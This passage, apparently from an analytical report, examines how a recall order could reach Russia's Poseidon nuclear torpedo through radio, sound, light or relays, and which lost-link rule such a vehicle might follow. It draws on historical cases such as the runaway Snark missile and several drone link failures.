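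The navy reported reception at "hundreds of feet" almost worldwide, with submarines moving at operational speed. According to a history on a University of Wisconsin site, a submarine off Florida received a message from Clam Lake at a depth of 400 feet (about 120 metres) in May 1982. At 76 Hz, that is just over four skin depths, or 37 decibels of absorption.

Because the channel was so slow, the navy used it as a "bellringer", a short alert telling the crew to come up and receive a longer message by faster means. In late 1994 the navy tested a mode that could send messages 4 or 13 times as long in the same time, at slightly shorter range. It had not approved this mode for the fleet when it wrote the 1995 plan.

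Depth is the main obstacle to recall. The data rate matters much less, because even the slowest of these channels could carry a recall order. At the Tinosa rate, a 32-bit code would take about 18 minutes. The Belgorod and the Khabarovsk could carry ten Poseidons between them. Sending each vehicle its own code six times, as Frankel proposed for missiles, would take about 18 hours, less than a third of the 57-hour run to New York.

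### Which ELF stations remain

The US Navy closed both its ELF sites on 30 September 2004. It said that better communications technology and changing requirements had made the system unnecessary (U.S. Navy, 2004). *Navy to Shut Down Sub Radio Transmitters* (Imrie, 2004) reported that the Navy would rely instead on 12 VLF transmitters around the world.

It is debatable how much submarines lost when ELF closed. FAS's *Extremely Low Frequency Communications Program*, last updated a few months before the closure, warned that without ELF they would have to run much slower and shallower to stay in contact. The navy had long argued that towed buoys and cables could help an enemy find a submarine. But when GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the case for another peacetime system, it found that the Pentagon's own data did not show that existing ways of receiving messages endangered submarines. The closure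 suggests that the navy eventually decided it could accept the limits on speed and depth. A submarine's captain can judge when it is safe to slow down and rise to listen, but an uncrewed torpedo would need a rule for this in its software.

Russia's ELF station, ZEVS, is on the Kola Peninsula near Murmansk and transmits at 82 Hz. Two electrodes about 60 kilometres apart feed current into the ground. Western observers noticed it in the early 1990s, and public references still list it as active but don't date its latest transmissions. If it still works, it is the obvious channel for signalling a shallow-running Poseidon.

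India has an operational VLF station, INS Kattabomman, and began adding ELF equipment in 2012. Public accounts disagree on whether the ELF equipment is now in service. China built a transmitter in or near the Dabie Mountains in 2015. The transmitter was part of a larger project, which China finished by January 2020 and which passed inspection that September. The installation is roughly the size of New York City. China describes it as a civilian facility for underground exploration, but it could also send messages to submarines.

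### Listening from a fast torpedo

A submarine's radio equipment is hard to adapt for a torpedo. In *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain*, a study for the French institute Ifri, Furgolle (2026) considers long antennas, towed antennas and buoys poorly suited to small underwater vehicles. Poseidon is over 20 metres long, so it has more room than most, but it is still far smaller than a submarine and perhaps much faster.

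Speed is probably the worst problem for a trailing wire. Drag rises roughly with the square of speed, so a wire towed at 70 knots would experience about eight times as much drag as at 25 knots. It would also stream out almost flat behind the vehicle instead of rising towards the surface. Even at submarine speeds, the US Navy at first struggled to build a buoyant cable that could cope with changes of speed and depth, according to the Naval Submarine League. Some of these cables were up to 1,000 feet (305 metres) long. Even if a vehicle at 1,000 metres could hold such a cable vertical, the tip would still be about 700 metres down, where absorption at 82 Hz is nearly 220 decibels.

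An antenna inside the hull would avoid the drag but sit close to the machinery. The Naval Submarine League names generators, the propeller shaft and other electrical loads as the main sources of interference aboard submarines. A torpedo has less room to separate them from the antenna. A wire can trail clear of this interference, but it generates small voltages of its own as it shakes in the Earth's magnetic field, and it would shake more at high speed.

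The vehicle also has no easy way to reply. US Navy submarines could not answer on ELF because a transmitter needs too much power and too large an antenna, and a torpedo would have the same limits. Moscow could send a recall repeatedly without learning whether the vehicle had received it. The vehicle would have to reply some other way, such as by sound or through a buoy with a satellite radio.

The designers could have the vehicle slow down and rise to listen at set times. Listening every six hours on a 57-hour run would give it nine chances to hear a recall. It might hear an ELF station at a depth of 100 metres, but to receive VLF it would have to bring an antenna to within perhaps 10 or 20 metres of the surface. Each ascent would take time and make the vehicle easier to find, and Russia built Poseidon to get past enemy defences. Whether its designers accepted these drawbacks is unknown.

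### New transmitters and receivers

Furgolle lists magnetic, atomic and quantum links among the technologies researchers were exploring at the start of 2026. He expects progress to speed up, but considers long-range or high-capacity underwater communication unrealistic with current technology.

Atomic and quantum receivers measure tiny magnetic fields by their effect on atoms. They are attractive for underwater reception because seawater suppresses a wave's electric field much more than its magnetic field. A sensitive magnetometer could be small enough to fit inside the hull and replace the trailing wire, though noise from the machinery would still be a problem.

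Greater sensitivity adds little depth. A receiver 1,000 times as sensitive, measured by power, gains 30 decibels, which adds about 96 metres at 82 Hz and only 6 metres at 20 kHz. Sending more slowly has the same effect. In an example from the Naval Submarine League, the transmitter spreads each bit over 1,000 short pulses and the receiver averages them, which also gains 30 decibels. Going from 120 metres to 1,000 at 76 Hz would take about 265 decibels.

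Even those gains assume that the receiver's own noise is the main interference. Near the surface, the main interference is usually radio noise from lightning, which travels around the world just as the signal does. Water weakens this noise and the signal together, so a better sensor doesn't help until both have faded to the level of the receiver's own noise. Below that depth, a better sensor could help a vehicle at perhaps 100 or 200 metres, which might be enough to make a Haeil recallable, or a Poseidon on a shallow leg of its route.

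Compact transmitters, such as those that spin or shake a magnet instead of driving current through miles of wire, could go aboard a ship or a buoy. An owner could signal a vehicle without a giant shore station, but only from close by. The field near a small magnetic source falls with the cube of the distance, and absorption by 300 metres of seawater weakens an 82 Hz signal by another 94 decibels. To use such a transmitter in mid-Atlantic, Russia would need to know almost exactly where its torpedo was and have a ship waiting there.

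*Electromagnetic signal propagation through lossy media via surface electromagnetic waves* (2024) reports sending 50 MHz signals about 60 metres through a swimming pool, where the skin depth was only 10 centimetres. Ordinary absorption over that distance, 600 skin depths, would have weakened the signal by more than 5,000 decibels. The researchers attribute the result to surface waves, which travel along a boundary and do not have to pass through the bulk of the water. Seawater also conducts much better than pool water, and its skin depth at that frequency is under 4 centimetres.

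Surface waves can also travel along the seabed. *Surface electromagnetic waves at gradual interfaces between lossy media* (2021) gives a calculation in which a 10 kHz wave travels about 50 metres along a sandy bottom before fading, compared with a skin depth of about 3 metres. That could help divers or robots working around a pipeline, and might even help to wake a Poseidon parked on the bottom next to a transmitter. But a torpedo running at mid-depth in the open ocean is hundreds of metres from both the surface and the seabed, and a surface wave would have to cross that water like any other signal.

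## Reaching a submerged vehicle by other means

Sound travels much farther through seawater than radio does. An 82 Hz radio signal loses 313 decibels by a depth of 1,000 metres, while a 1 kHz sound loses about 70 decibels to absorption over 1,000 kilometres. An owner could also signal with light, have the vehicle rise to a depth that radio can reach, or place relays along its route.

### How sound travels

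Sound is a pressure wave, so seawater's electrical conductivity does not weaken it, but some of its energy still turns into heat. *Sound absorption based on ocean measurements. Part II* (Francois and Garrison, 1982) gives the standard formula, which adds the absorption by water itself to that by dissolved magnesium sulfate and boric acid. Absorption rises steeply with frequency. For water at 0 °C, Engineering ToolBox gives 0.03 decibels per kilometre at 500 Hz, 0.07 at 1 kHz and 1.3 at 10 kHz. Over 1,000 kilometres, that comes to 30, 70 and 1,300 decibels, so a long-range signal has to stay at about 1 kHz or below.

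Sound also weakens as it spreads, losing 20 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance if it spreads equally in all directions. The deep sound channel roughly halves that loss. The channel forms because water usually gets colder with depth, which slows sound, until the temperature levels off and the rising pressure speeds sound up again. Sound bends towards the slower water, as CCCOnline explains, so much of it stays near the depth where it travels slowest and never reaches the surface or the seabed. *Heard Island feasibility test* (Burenkov, Gavrilov and colleagues, 1991) reports that in 1991 a research ship in the Atlantic picked up 57 Hz signals from a source 12,500 kilometres away, near Heard Island in the southern Indian Ocean.

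In mid-latitudes the centre of the sound channel lies roughly 800 to 1,000 metres down, close to Poseidon's reported maximum depth. Polar seas tend to carry sound less well because the coldest water is often near the surface, where sound scatters off ice and waves. *Long Range Acoustic Communications and Navigation in the Arctic* (Freitag, Ball and colleagues, 2016) reports that a 900 Hz system had a range of over 400 kilometres in the waters north of Alaska, where a layer of cold water formed a shallow channel, but only about 100 kilometres in those north of Svalbard. A Poseidon setting out from the Barents Sea might therefore begin its run where sound carries poorly.

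Echoes blur an acoustic signal because sound reaches the receiver by many paths, some reflected off the surface or the bottom. The copies arrive spread over tens of milliseconds, so one bit overlaps the next. Ships, breaking waves and cracking ice add noise. Li, Chitre and Stojanovic (2025) warn in *Underwater acoustic communications* that wind, tides, bubbles and passing ships can interrupt a link for tens of minutes or hours.

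### Measured ranges and error rates

In April 1999, a 20.5 Hz sound source at the northern edge of the Barents Sea sent data across the Arctic Ocean to a receiver in the Chukchi Sea, about 2,720 kilometres away. It sent 2 bits per second with almost no errors (Mikhalevsky, Baggeroer and Song, 2014, *Transarctic acoustic telemetry*). At that rate, sending one of Frankel's 32-bit recall codes would take 16 seconds.

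Shorter links can carry data at higher rates. *Experiment results of long-range time reversal communication in deep water* (Shimura, 2015) describes Japanese tests for a planned long-range uncrewed vehicle. The tests achieved 100 bits per second at 1,000 kilometres and 400 at 600 kilometres. *Cross-domain channel estimation and equalization* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2025) reports error-free transmission over 595 kilometres.

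The receiver behind the 1999 result was a 525-metre string of eight hydrophones (underwater microphones), which a torpedo could not carry. Multiple hydrophones help a receiver separate the signal from its echoes.

Even a long array can receive a signal poorly without further processing. In a 2004 North Pacific experiment, Udovydchenkov, Brown and colleagues used 40 hydrophones to isolate the sound travelling closest to the centre of the channel, but did nothing else to undo the echoes (*Weakly dispersive modal pulse propagation in the North Pacific Ocean*, 2013). The signal carried 37.5 bits per second. At about 50 kilometres, 291 of 330 receptions had no errors. At about 500 kilometres, only 6.5 percent had none, though about 72 percent had fewer than one bit in ten wrong. If one bit in ten is wrong at random, a 32-bit code arrives intact only about 3 percent of the time.

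Error correction solves much of this problem. Widmer, Lev and Costabile's *Demonstration of a Low-Frequency, Long-Range Acoustic Communications System* describes American trials in the early 1990s that added extra bits to each message so the receiver could correct errors. In the first trial, over 100 nautical miles, more than 90 percent of 168 messages got through. In a later trial with a stronger code, all 150 messages sent at up to about 43 bits per second arrived, but all 21 sent at 80 or more failed. A recall order is short enough to send slowly, with plenty of extra bits.

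### Delay, Doppler shift and the vehicle's own noise

Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so an acoustic order takes 11 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres and 56 minutes to travel 5,000. In 56 minutes, a vehicle moving at 70 knots covers another 65 nautical miles. The delay matters little early in a 57-hour run, but near the end it could mean the order arrives too late.

The vehicle's speed also distorts the signal. Seventy knots is 36 metres per second, or about 2.4 percent of the speed of sound. If the vehicle is heading directly away from the source, every frequency drops by that percentage and the message lasts longer by the same proportion. A 900 Hz tone arrives about 22 Hz too low, while the Arctic system that Freitag and colleagues built uses a band only 25 Hz wide. Its one-minute message would last about 1.4 seconds longer, putting the receiver 36 symbols out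 of step by the end.

A receiver that knows the frequency shift can correct for it. Widmer and colleagues put a steady tone at each edge of the frequency band so the receiver could measure how far the tones had moved. A torpedo could also estimate the shift from its own speed and heading.

Most published trials, however, involve much slower movement. In *Long-range acoustic communication in deep water using a towed array* (2011), Song, Cho and colleagues towed the source at 2 to 3 knots and the receiver at 3.5. One set of recordings in the *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026) comes from a transmitter moving at up to 1.5 metres per second, about 4% of Poseidon's reported speed.

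Noise is probably a bigger obstacle than Doppler shift. Turbulent water flowing over the hull causes pressure fluctuations at the hydrophone that mask faint signals. *A Review of Flow Noise Research* (Leehey, 1966) found that this matters for fast submarines and torpedoes. *The impact of flow noise on towed and hull mounted acoustical sensors*, a Norwegian defence study by FFI, found that the noise rises sharply with speed. The pressure fluctuations grow roughly with the square of speed, so going from 25 to 70 knots adds about 18 decibels. Where flow noise is the main interference, the source would have to be about 60 times as powerful to compensate.

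Better processing may recover some of that loss, though slowing down to listen is simpler. Godin's *Application of Machine-Learning Techniques to Improve AUV Performance as a Passive Sonar* describes a project to separate an underwater vehicle's own noise from outside sounds in real time, using one hydrophone.

### Blue-green light

Blue-green light penetrates seawater better than other colours, but Li and colleagues put its limit at about 100 metres, depending on how clear the water is. A naval weapons textbook on the FAS site gives tens of metres. An aircraft or satellite could shine a laser into the sea, but the vehicle would have to be fairly shallow, and the owner would have to know where to aim.

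Sending the code by light from a nearby relay would avoid the long path down from the surface. A torpedo travelling at 70 knots would cross a lit area 200 metres wide in less than six seconds, which is long enough to receive a 32-bit code if the torpedo passes within 100 metres of the relay and its sensor faces the right way. *Channel modeling for underwater scattered light communication* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that underwater optical links need strict alignment and that objects can block them, and it studies ways of using scattered light to get round both problems.

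Light is attractive mainly for its high data rate. Li and colleagues describe a robot that used a slow acoustic link to find an underwater sensor, then switched to light to collect a large amount of data. A recall order is so short that a relay close enough to use light could usually send it by sound instead.

### Coming up or releasing a buoy

Satellite radio works again once an antenna is above the water, so the vehicle could surface, raise a mast from just below the surface, or send up a buoy.

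The time lost is modest. Suppose a Poseidon at 1,000 metres slows to 10 knots and climbs at an angle of 30 degrees. It would need about six and a half minutes to reach the surface and the same time to descend. With a few minutes of listening, each check would take about 20 minutes and put the vehicle about 20 nautical miles behind. Nine checks on the way from the Barents Sea to New York would add about two and a half hours to the 57-hour run.

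The loss of concealment is probably more serious. Near the surface, radar could detect a mast, and the vehicle would come within reach of weapons that cannot dive to 1,000 metres. Slowing down would offset part of the risk by making the vehicle quieter. FAS describes a "tactical speed" at which a submarine is quiet enough to track others without being detected. A Poseidon at 70 knots is presumably far above any such speed and relies on depth and speed for protection, both of which it would have to give up to use a satellite.

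Regular checks would also make the vehicle predictable. Two sightings six hours apart would reveal its course and average speed, and an enemy could wait near where it was due to come up next. The owner could reduce this risk by broadcasting the recall continuously, which would let the vehicle come up at irregular times that nobody else needed to know.

A buoy lets the vehicle stay deep, but the buoy still has to pass the order to the vehicle. If the buoy detaches and relays the order by sound, with a range of 10 kilometres, a vehicle travelling at 70 knots will be out of range in less than five minutes. If the buoy stays attached by cable, the vehicle has to drag more than a kilometre of cable or slow down. The vehicle would also need a new buoy for every check, and each one might reveal to an enemy where the vehicle had been. Sea ice can rule out both methods. Freitag and colleagues developed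 their Arctic system because surfacing under ice can be risky or impossible.

### Relays in the sea

A relay on the surface or the seabed could receive a recall order by radio or cable and repeat it as sound. Li and colleagues report growing interest in permanent coastal networks of this kind, but say commercial underwater networks today rarely have more than a few nodes.

Covering an ocean would take far more relays. The route from the Barents Sea to New York is about 7,400 kilometres long. If each relay had a range of 100 kilometres, as in the water north of Svalbard, 37 of them could just cover it. With a range of 400 kilometres, 10 would be enough. Both figures assume the vehicle keeps to a route fixed in advance. If it were free to go anywhere, the owner would have to cover the whole ocean. Chen's *Chinese scientists develop long-distance underwater communication in South China Sea*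 reports a test in which a device 200 metres down picked up signals from 105 kilometres away. The researchers said their system could cover more than 30,000 square kilometres and help in communicating with "smart weapons". Covering the North Atlantic, which has an area of about 41 million square kilometres, would take well over 1,000 such systems.

A few powerful low-frequency sources would be more practical. Howe and Miller propose something like GPS for the ocean, in which a small number of acoustic sources serve any number of cheap receivers. Land and undersea ridges would still block some paths, including some between the Barents Sea and the open Atlantic. Loud sources would also be easy to locate. Chen says the Chinese team was working on disguising its signals as whale song.

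Any network also needs upkeep. Freitag and colleagues placed their buoys on the Arctic ice in March 2014, and by the autumn some were failing or drifting away. All ten floats deployed with them were lost without reporting any data, because of an unknown flaw in their configuration or programming. Seabed nodes do not drift, but ships have to replace their batteries unless a cable supplies power.

Relay vehicles could go where the owner needed them, but they would have to wait ahead of a Poseidon because they could not keep up with it. Recent trials have been more modest. *Simulation & AI Train UUV Swarms for Autonomous Undersea Warfare* (James, 2025) reports that the American contractor SAIC ran four uncrewed vehicles in the 2025 exercise Talisman Sabre. The vehicles communicated by sound while tracking targets at depths of 1 to 10 metres. They coped with delays and noise partly by predicting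 what would happen next, and SAIC designed them to need little central control.

Furgolle considers fully autonomous military use of underwater drones to be at a very early stage. Remote control by sound is much older. He describes SPURV, an American research vehicle developed from the 1950s, which could dive to 3,000 metres and was controlled by sound. Poseidon is harder to control this way because of its speed and its distance from the sender.

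### Listening windows

A vehicle that has to slow down or rise to receive messages will do so only at intervals. In the Arctic system, for example, each buoy wakes six times a day, checks for new commands by satellite and transmits in its own four-minute slot. The vehicles under the ice switch on their receivers for the same 30 minutes, using clocks that drift by less than a millisecond a day. Each transmission carries the buoy's position in 5 bytes and has room for up to 4 more bytes of commands, exactly enough for a 32-bit recall code.

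An order sent just after a check has to wait for the next one. If the vehicle checks every six hours, the order may wait six hours, during which a vehicle at 70 knots covers 420 nautical miles. The average wait is three hours. More frequent checks shorten the wait, but the vehicle then spends more of its journey slow and exposed:

| Time between checks | Distance covered during the longest wait | Share of the journey spent on 20-minute checks |
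|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 70 nautical miles | 33 percent |
| 3 hours | 210 nautical miles | 11 percent |
| 6 hours | 420 nautical miles | 6 percent |
| 12 hours | 840 nautical miles | 3 percent |

An order sent by sound from 5,000 kilometres away takes 56 minutes to arrive, which increases the longest wait to nearly seven hours. The sender may also know only roughly where the vehicle is, and would then have to repeat the order for long enough to be sure that it arrives while the receiver is on.

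Repetition helps with failed messages too. If one message in ten fails and failures are independent, three in a row will fail only once in 1,000 times. But bad conditions can last for hours, so neighbouring windows may fail together, and the vehicle then follows its lost-link rule.

Short routes leave few chances to receive a recall order. From near Bermuda, a Poseidon at 70 knots would reach New York in 10.7 hours, and a six-hourly schedule would give it only one check. An order sent after that check would come too late, even with 330 nautical miles left. The designers could add a last check closer to the target, but the vehicle would have to slow down and rise where enemy patrols are likely to be heaviest.

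## What the vehicle does when no message comes

A vehicle that can receive a recall will get no message at most of its listening checks, usually because nobody has sent one. Its designers therefore have to fix a lost-link rule before launch, which sets what the vehicle does when no message arrives. The wrong rule can let an attack go ahead after a broken link has blocked its recall, or stop an attack that the government still wants.

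### Why silence is ambiguous

When no message comes, the vehicle cannot tell from its receiver which of three things has happened. Nobody may have ordered a recall, in which case the owner wants the attack to continue. Someone may have sent a recall that the vehicle missed, perhaps because it was too deep or the sea was too noisy. Or the people who could have sent a recall may be dead, in which case the vehicle can only follow the wishes its owner had at launch.

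Regular test messages would remove some of the doubt. In late 1958 Strategic Air Command kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air on a route over Canada and Greenland. According to the National Security Archive, headquarters sent the crews frequent messages that needed no answer, and a different kind of message would have committed them to combat. A crew that stopped receiving the routine messages could tell that something was wrong with the link.

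A torpedo could listen for a routine signal in the same way. A signal that arrived without a recall would show that nobody had ordered one by the time the signal was sent. If no signal arrived, the link would be down, but the torpedo could not distinguish a broken antenna from a destroyed capital.

### Five lost-link rules

A fail-safe rule stops the attack when communication is lost, and a fail-deadly rule lets it go ahead.

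| What the vehicle does after silence | Type | What an enemy gains by causing silence |
|---|---|---|
| Continues to the target | Fail-deadly | No protection, because silence only prevents a recall |
| Turns back | Fail-safe | The attack stops, but the owner may be able to use the weapon again |
| Waits | Fail-safe during the wait; afterwards it depends on the next step | Time to negotiate or to find the vehicle |
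| Disarms | Fail-safe | The attack stops for good |
| Continues only while a periodic permission keeps arriving | Fail-safe | The attack stops if the enemy can interrupt the link for long enough |

Continuing the attack is the only one of these rules that works without a regular signal. If a recall were the only message a vehicle could receive, and it treated silence as a lost link, it would turn back or disarm on every mission. The other rules therefore need either a regular test signal or a regular permission message. A test signal shows only that the link works, and an automatic station could keep sending it after the leaders had died. A permission message also shows that someone with authority still wants the attack.

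If a vehicle is set to continue its attack when no message comes, the target country has a reason to preserve its enemy's communications. If Poseidons were on their way to New York under this rule, the United States would have a reason not to destroy Russia's transmitters, at least while it hoped to negotiate a recall.

Turning back suits an aircraft that has a runway to return to. A Poseidon would have to bring a nuclear warhead and a running reactor back to a port that might no longer exist. Disarming avoids the return trip, but the owner could then lose a weapon because of a brief link fault.

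If the vehicle is designed to wait for a message, its designers still need a second rule for what it does when the wait ends. A torpedo might be able to wait on the seabed for a long time, but a cruise missile has to keep flying until something on board fails. If the second rule is to attack, the system is still fail-deadly, with a delay.

If the vehicle needs periodic permission to continue, the owner can stop the attack by sending nothing, without relying on a recall order to get through. However, any break in the link can also stop a mission the owner still wants.

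### Rules in earlier nuclear weapons

The Mark 45, an American nuclear torpedo in service from 1963 to 1976, trailed a wire back to the submarine. According to the naval history site NavWeaps, only a signal along that wire could detonate the warhead, and this arrangement met the requirement for positive control of the warhead. The torpedo had no contact or proximity fuse, so the warhead would not explode if the wire broke. The conventional Mark 48, which replaced it, can attack with or without its wire.

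With the Mark 45, a navy once accepted a nuclear torpedo that depended on its link. But the torpedo's range was at most about 14 kilometres, or some 11 minutes at 40 knots, and its link was a wire, which avoids most of the problems of sending signals through seawater. No vehicle could trail a wire for the 7,400 kilometres from the Barents Sea to New York.

The Nike Hercules, an American air defence missile that could carry a nuclear warhead, needed continuous permission from the ground to keep flying. Ground radar sent it coded guidance pulses, and if they stopped for about two seconds, the missile destroyed itself, according to the Nike Historical Society's *Hercules Missile FUNCTIONAL DISCRIPTION*. When the missile was used against targets on the ground, a command from the ground armed an air-pressure fuse and switched off the self-destruct circuits, so losing the link after that no longer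 stopped the attack.

A lost-link rule can therefore change during a mission. Frankel's disable code, which would switch off a missile's recall function once leaders were certain, has a similar effect. A Poseidon could wait for orders under a fail-safe rule early in a crisis, then switch to a fail-deadly rule when it receives the order to strike.

Russia has not published the rule Poseidon follows when no message comes. If the torpedo is mainly for retaliation, it is most likely set to continue, because under a fail-safe rule a first strike that destroyed Moscow's transmitters would also stop the torpedoes already at sea. The Soviet Union had a similar worry about its missiles, and its Perimeter system was meant to pass launch authority to duty officers if the leadership was gone. If Russia means to use Poseidon as a threat early in a crisis, a fail-safe rule makes more sense, at least until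 the strike order.

### A model with invented numbers

A small model shows how much the choice of rule matters. Its numbers are invented and describe no real weapon. Suppose leaders order a recall in 10 percent of missions, and the vehicle has a 30 percent chance of missing any given message.

If the vehicle continues when it receives no message, 3 percent of all missions end in unwanted attacks, because the owner wants to cancel 10 percent of missions and the vehicle misses the recall in 30 percent of those. If the vehicle instead needs permission to attack, the owner can prevent those attacks by withholding it. But the owner still wants the attack in 90 percent of missions, and the vehicle misses the permission in 30 percent of those, so it aborts 27 percent of all missions when the owner wanted it to attack.

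If a vehicle has four chances to listen, and each independently fails 30 percent of the time, it misses a recall 0.3⁴, or 0.8 percent, of the time. But if all four messages come from one transmitter, which has a 20 percent chance of being destroyed before it can send any of them, the miss rate rises to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.0081, or about 21 percent. This removes most of the gain from listening four times.

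| Link | Messages missed | Unwanted attacks if the vehicle continues on silence | Wanted attacks aborted if it needs a permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chance to listen | 30% | 3% | 27% |
| Four independent chances | 0.8% | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| Four chances, one transmitter at 20% risk | 21% | 2.1% | 19% |
| Four chances, two transmitters at separate 20% risks | 4.8% | 0.5% | 4.3% |

The last two columns are shares of all missions, and the permission column assumes that any one permission is enough.

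Repeated attempts protect only against failures that affect each attempt independently. With one vulnerable transmitter, even 100 listening chances would leave a miss rate of 20 percent. A second transmitter helps much more, provided the same attack would not destroy both. A dead receiver on board would also defeat every attempt, as would a software fault common to every vehicle of the type.

The risk of losing a transmitter also depends on the situation. Frankel expected communications to be intact after an accidental launch in peacetime, so the 0.8 percent figure is the better guide there. In a nuclear war, the 20 percent risk might be far too low.

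Apart from rounding, each figure in the permission column is nine times the one beside it, because missions the owner still wants outnumber recalled ones by nine to one. Improving the link makes both kinds of failure rarer but does not settle which rule is better. On these numbers, an owner should require a permission if an unwanted nuclear attack is more than nine times as bad as a wanted one that fails. Most people would probably agree that it is, but a government that depends on the weapon to deter a first strike may not, since an enemy who knows that the weapon will not attack without a message has less to fear from it.

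In the model, silence on a poor link is also weak evidence that no recall has been ordered. Before the vehicle listens, there is a 10 percent chance that its owner has ordered a recall. After one silent check with a 30 percent miss rate, the chance is still about 3.2 percent (3 in 93). After four silent checks, it is below 0.1 percent if the link's failures are independent. If the link is dead, silence is no evidence either way, and the chance stays at 10 percent.

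Requiring repeated permissions can also abort missions the owner wants. A vehicle that had to receive all four permissions would complete only 24 percent of those missions. It could instead abort only after missing four in a row. On the 57-hour run from the Barents Sea, with a check every six hours, permissions missed by chance would then abort 3.6 percent of wanted missions. But if the owner stopped sending permissions, the vehicle might take 24 hours to react, and stopping after hour 36 would be too late. An explicit recall could still get through at the last check, at hour 54, so a careful designer might use both recall messages and repeated permissions.

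In Air Force tests of its Fail Safe bombers, the order to continue reached 95 percent of the aircraft, according to the State Department text of a 1958 Air Force memorandum. The other 5 percent would have abandoned a real attack. That is much better than the model's 30 percent, but the tests took place in peacetime, with crews aboard and radio signals that only had to travel through air.

### The Snark that flew on

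A nuclear-capable missile once failed to respond to repeated destruct commands, and more transmitters could not have fixed the problem. On 5 December 1956 the Air Force launched a Snark, an early long-range cruise missile, from Cape Canaveral on a test flight to the Puerto Rico area and back. *The Day They Lost the Snark* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004) describes how it drifted eight miles to the right for every 100 miles it flew and stopped responding to steering commands.

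The safety officer on Mayaguana, in the Bahamas, sent the destruct signal, but it had no effect. Stations on Grand Turk, Puerto Rico and St Lucia picked up the missile in turn, and their commands also failed. Fighters took off from Puerto Rico too late to catch it. Radar last showed it off Venezuela, heading for the Amazon. CSIS's *SM-62 Snark* reports that a farmer found it in the Brazilian rainforest in 1983, though Air & Space Forces Magazine calls its final location uncertain.

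The Air Force's analysts concluded that the destruct system failed because the voltage on the missile's main electrical line had fallen too low to switch the system to its emergency battery. Four stations could try to stop the missile, but all four depended on the same onboard circuit. Later Snarks had a second power line.

Even a rule to destroy the missile if no message came might not have helped, because the device carrying out the rule would have needed power too. The case is weaker evidence about how often a modern recall link would fail, because the Snark was a notoriously unreliable test vehicle. Northrop, its maker, had launched 11 "recoverable" early models in 1954 and 1955 and recovered none.

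### Fire Scout and Shadow

The Snark's receiver could not act on the commands sent to it. In two later accidents the link broke, and the rule for what the vehicle should do in that case did not work.

On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators at Patuxent River, Maryland, lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes after take-off. The Navy had programmed it to return to base if it lost contact, according to FlightGlobal (2010), but it veered north-west into restricted airspace near Washington. The helicopter was about 40 miles from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station.

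The Navy blamed a "software anomaly", which it then corrected. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a command apparently arrived just as the helicopter was about to start its lost-link routine, and cancelled the routine. If so, receiving that command did more harm than receiving nothing would have. A vehicle with listening windows would give such a fault many chances to appear, because it would move in and out of contact at every check.

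The Fire Scout was still in testing, and a nuclear weapon's software would presumably face much stricter review. But the Fire Scout's operators had a second ground station within range, while the operators of a torpedo at depth might have no backup link to it.

The same helicopter also illustrates the opposite danger, that an operator could stop a mission by accident. Fox News reports that an operator unintentionally started a Fire Scout's self-destruct sequence. The sequence needed several more steps, and the aircraft survived. Frankel's requirement for a long code would make such a slip much less likely to destroy a missile.

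On 31 January 2017, the Army lost contact with a Shadow, a small surveillance drone, almost immediately after launching it from Fort Huachuca, Arizona. A Shadow that loses contact should fly back to its launch site or circle while it tries to reconnect, according to The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL* (2017). This one flew about 630 miles without human control, although its radio link had a range of only 77 miles. A hiker found it in a tree near Denver on 9 February.

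Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, told Stars and Stripes that the drone's emergency programming might have failed and that it might have kept to its last heading. The radar track only partly fits a constant heading, because it includes a sharp turn north in New Mexico. The Army had not announced a cause when Stars and Stripes reported on the flight, so the accident can't be attributed to a particular component.

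The incident does show how wrong an owner can be about a vehicle that has stopped communicating. After searching the area, the Army wrongly concluded that the drone had probably disintegrated near the base. A government that made the same mistake about a nuclear vehicle might tell the target country that the danger was over while the weapon was still on its way.

### When the rule itself does the damage

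A lost-link rule can also cause an accident when it works as written. On 24 September 2020, an MQ-9A Reaper drone was rolling down a runway in Kuwait after landing when another crew tried to launch a different Reaper on the same radio frequency. The first aircraft lost its link and began to turn. According to Air Combat Command, its engine went to full power for take-off, as the lost-link procedure required. The drone ran off the runway with catastrophic damage. A second Reaper accident, in August 2023, also involved a link lost at touchdown and an automatic attempt to go round again, although the U.S. Air Force investigation partly blamed the crew.

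Climbing away is sensible for a drone that loses contact in the air, but not for one already on the ground. The designers of a nuclear vehicle would likewise have to anticipate when a rule for lost contact would be wrong during a journey lasting days. For example, a rule to rise and search for a signal might be harmless in mid-ocean but expose the vehicle near an enemy coast.

Investigators cannot always find out why a link failed. Air Combat Command's *MQ-1B ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION RELEASED* attributes the crash of a Predator drone on 4 September 2017 to a lost link that the crew could not restore "for unknown reasons". The Air Force could study the whole accident afterwards, but a torpedo's onboard computer would have to interpret the lack of messages while it was happening.

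When everything else fails, drone operators can have the aircraft shot down. The Register reports that a Reaper over Afghanistan did not follow its safety routine and that a crewed American fighter shot it down before it could cross a border. A country could in principle do the same to its own stray cruise missile, but it would have much less hope of catching a Poseidon at 70 knots and a depth of 1,000 metres.

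### The disputed loss of the RQ-170

On 29 November 2011 the CIA lost contact with an RQ-170 Sentinel stealth drone, which came down in Iran largely intact. According to Dawn, its designers had programmed it to fly back to base if it lost its data link. Accounts differ on why it did not return.

In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an Iranian engineer said that Iranian specialists cut the drone's link because they knew this would put it on autopilot. He said they then fed it false satellite-navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran while its computer placed it at its base in Afghanistan.

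American officials mostly blamed a malfunction. Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) reported that they suspected the navigation system. According to Fox News, a ten-week CIA review later pointed to one of the drone's three main data streams, and a congressional official familiar with the review ruled out Iranian interference. But the investigators could not reproduce the fault, and another official cited American reports of false navigation signals, according to The Washington Free Beacon. A malfunction is the better supported explanation because it rests on an official review, but the public evidence is not conclusive.

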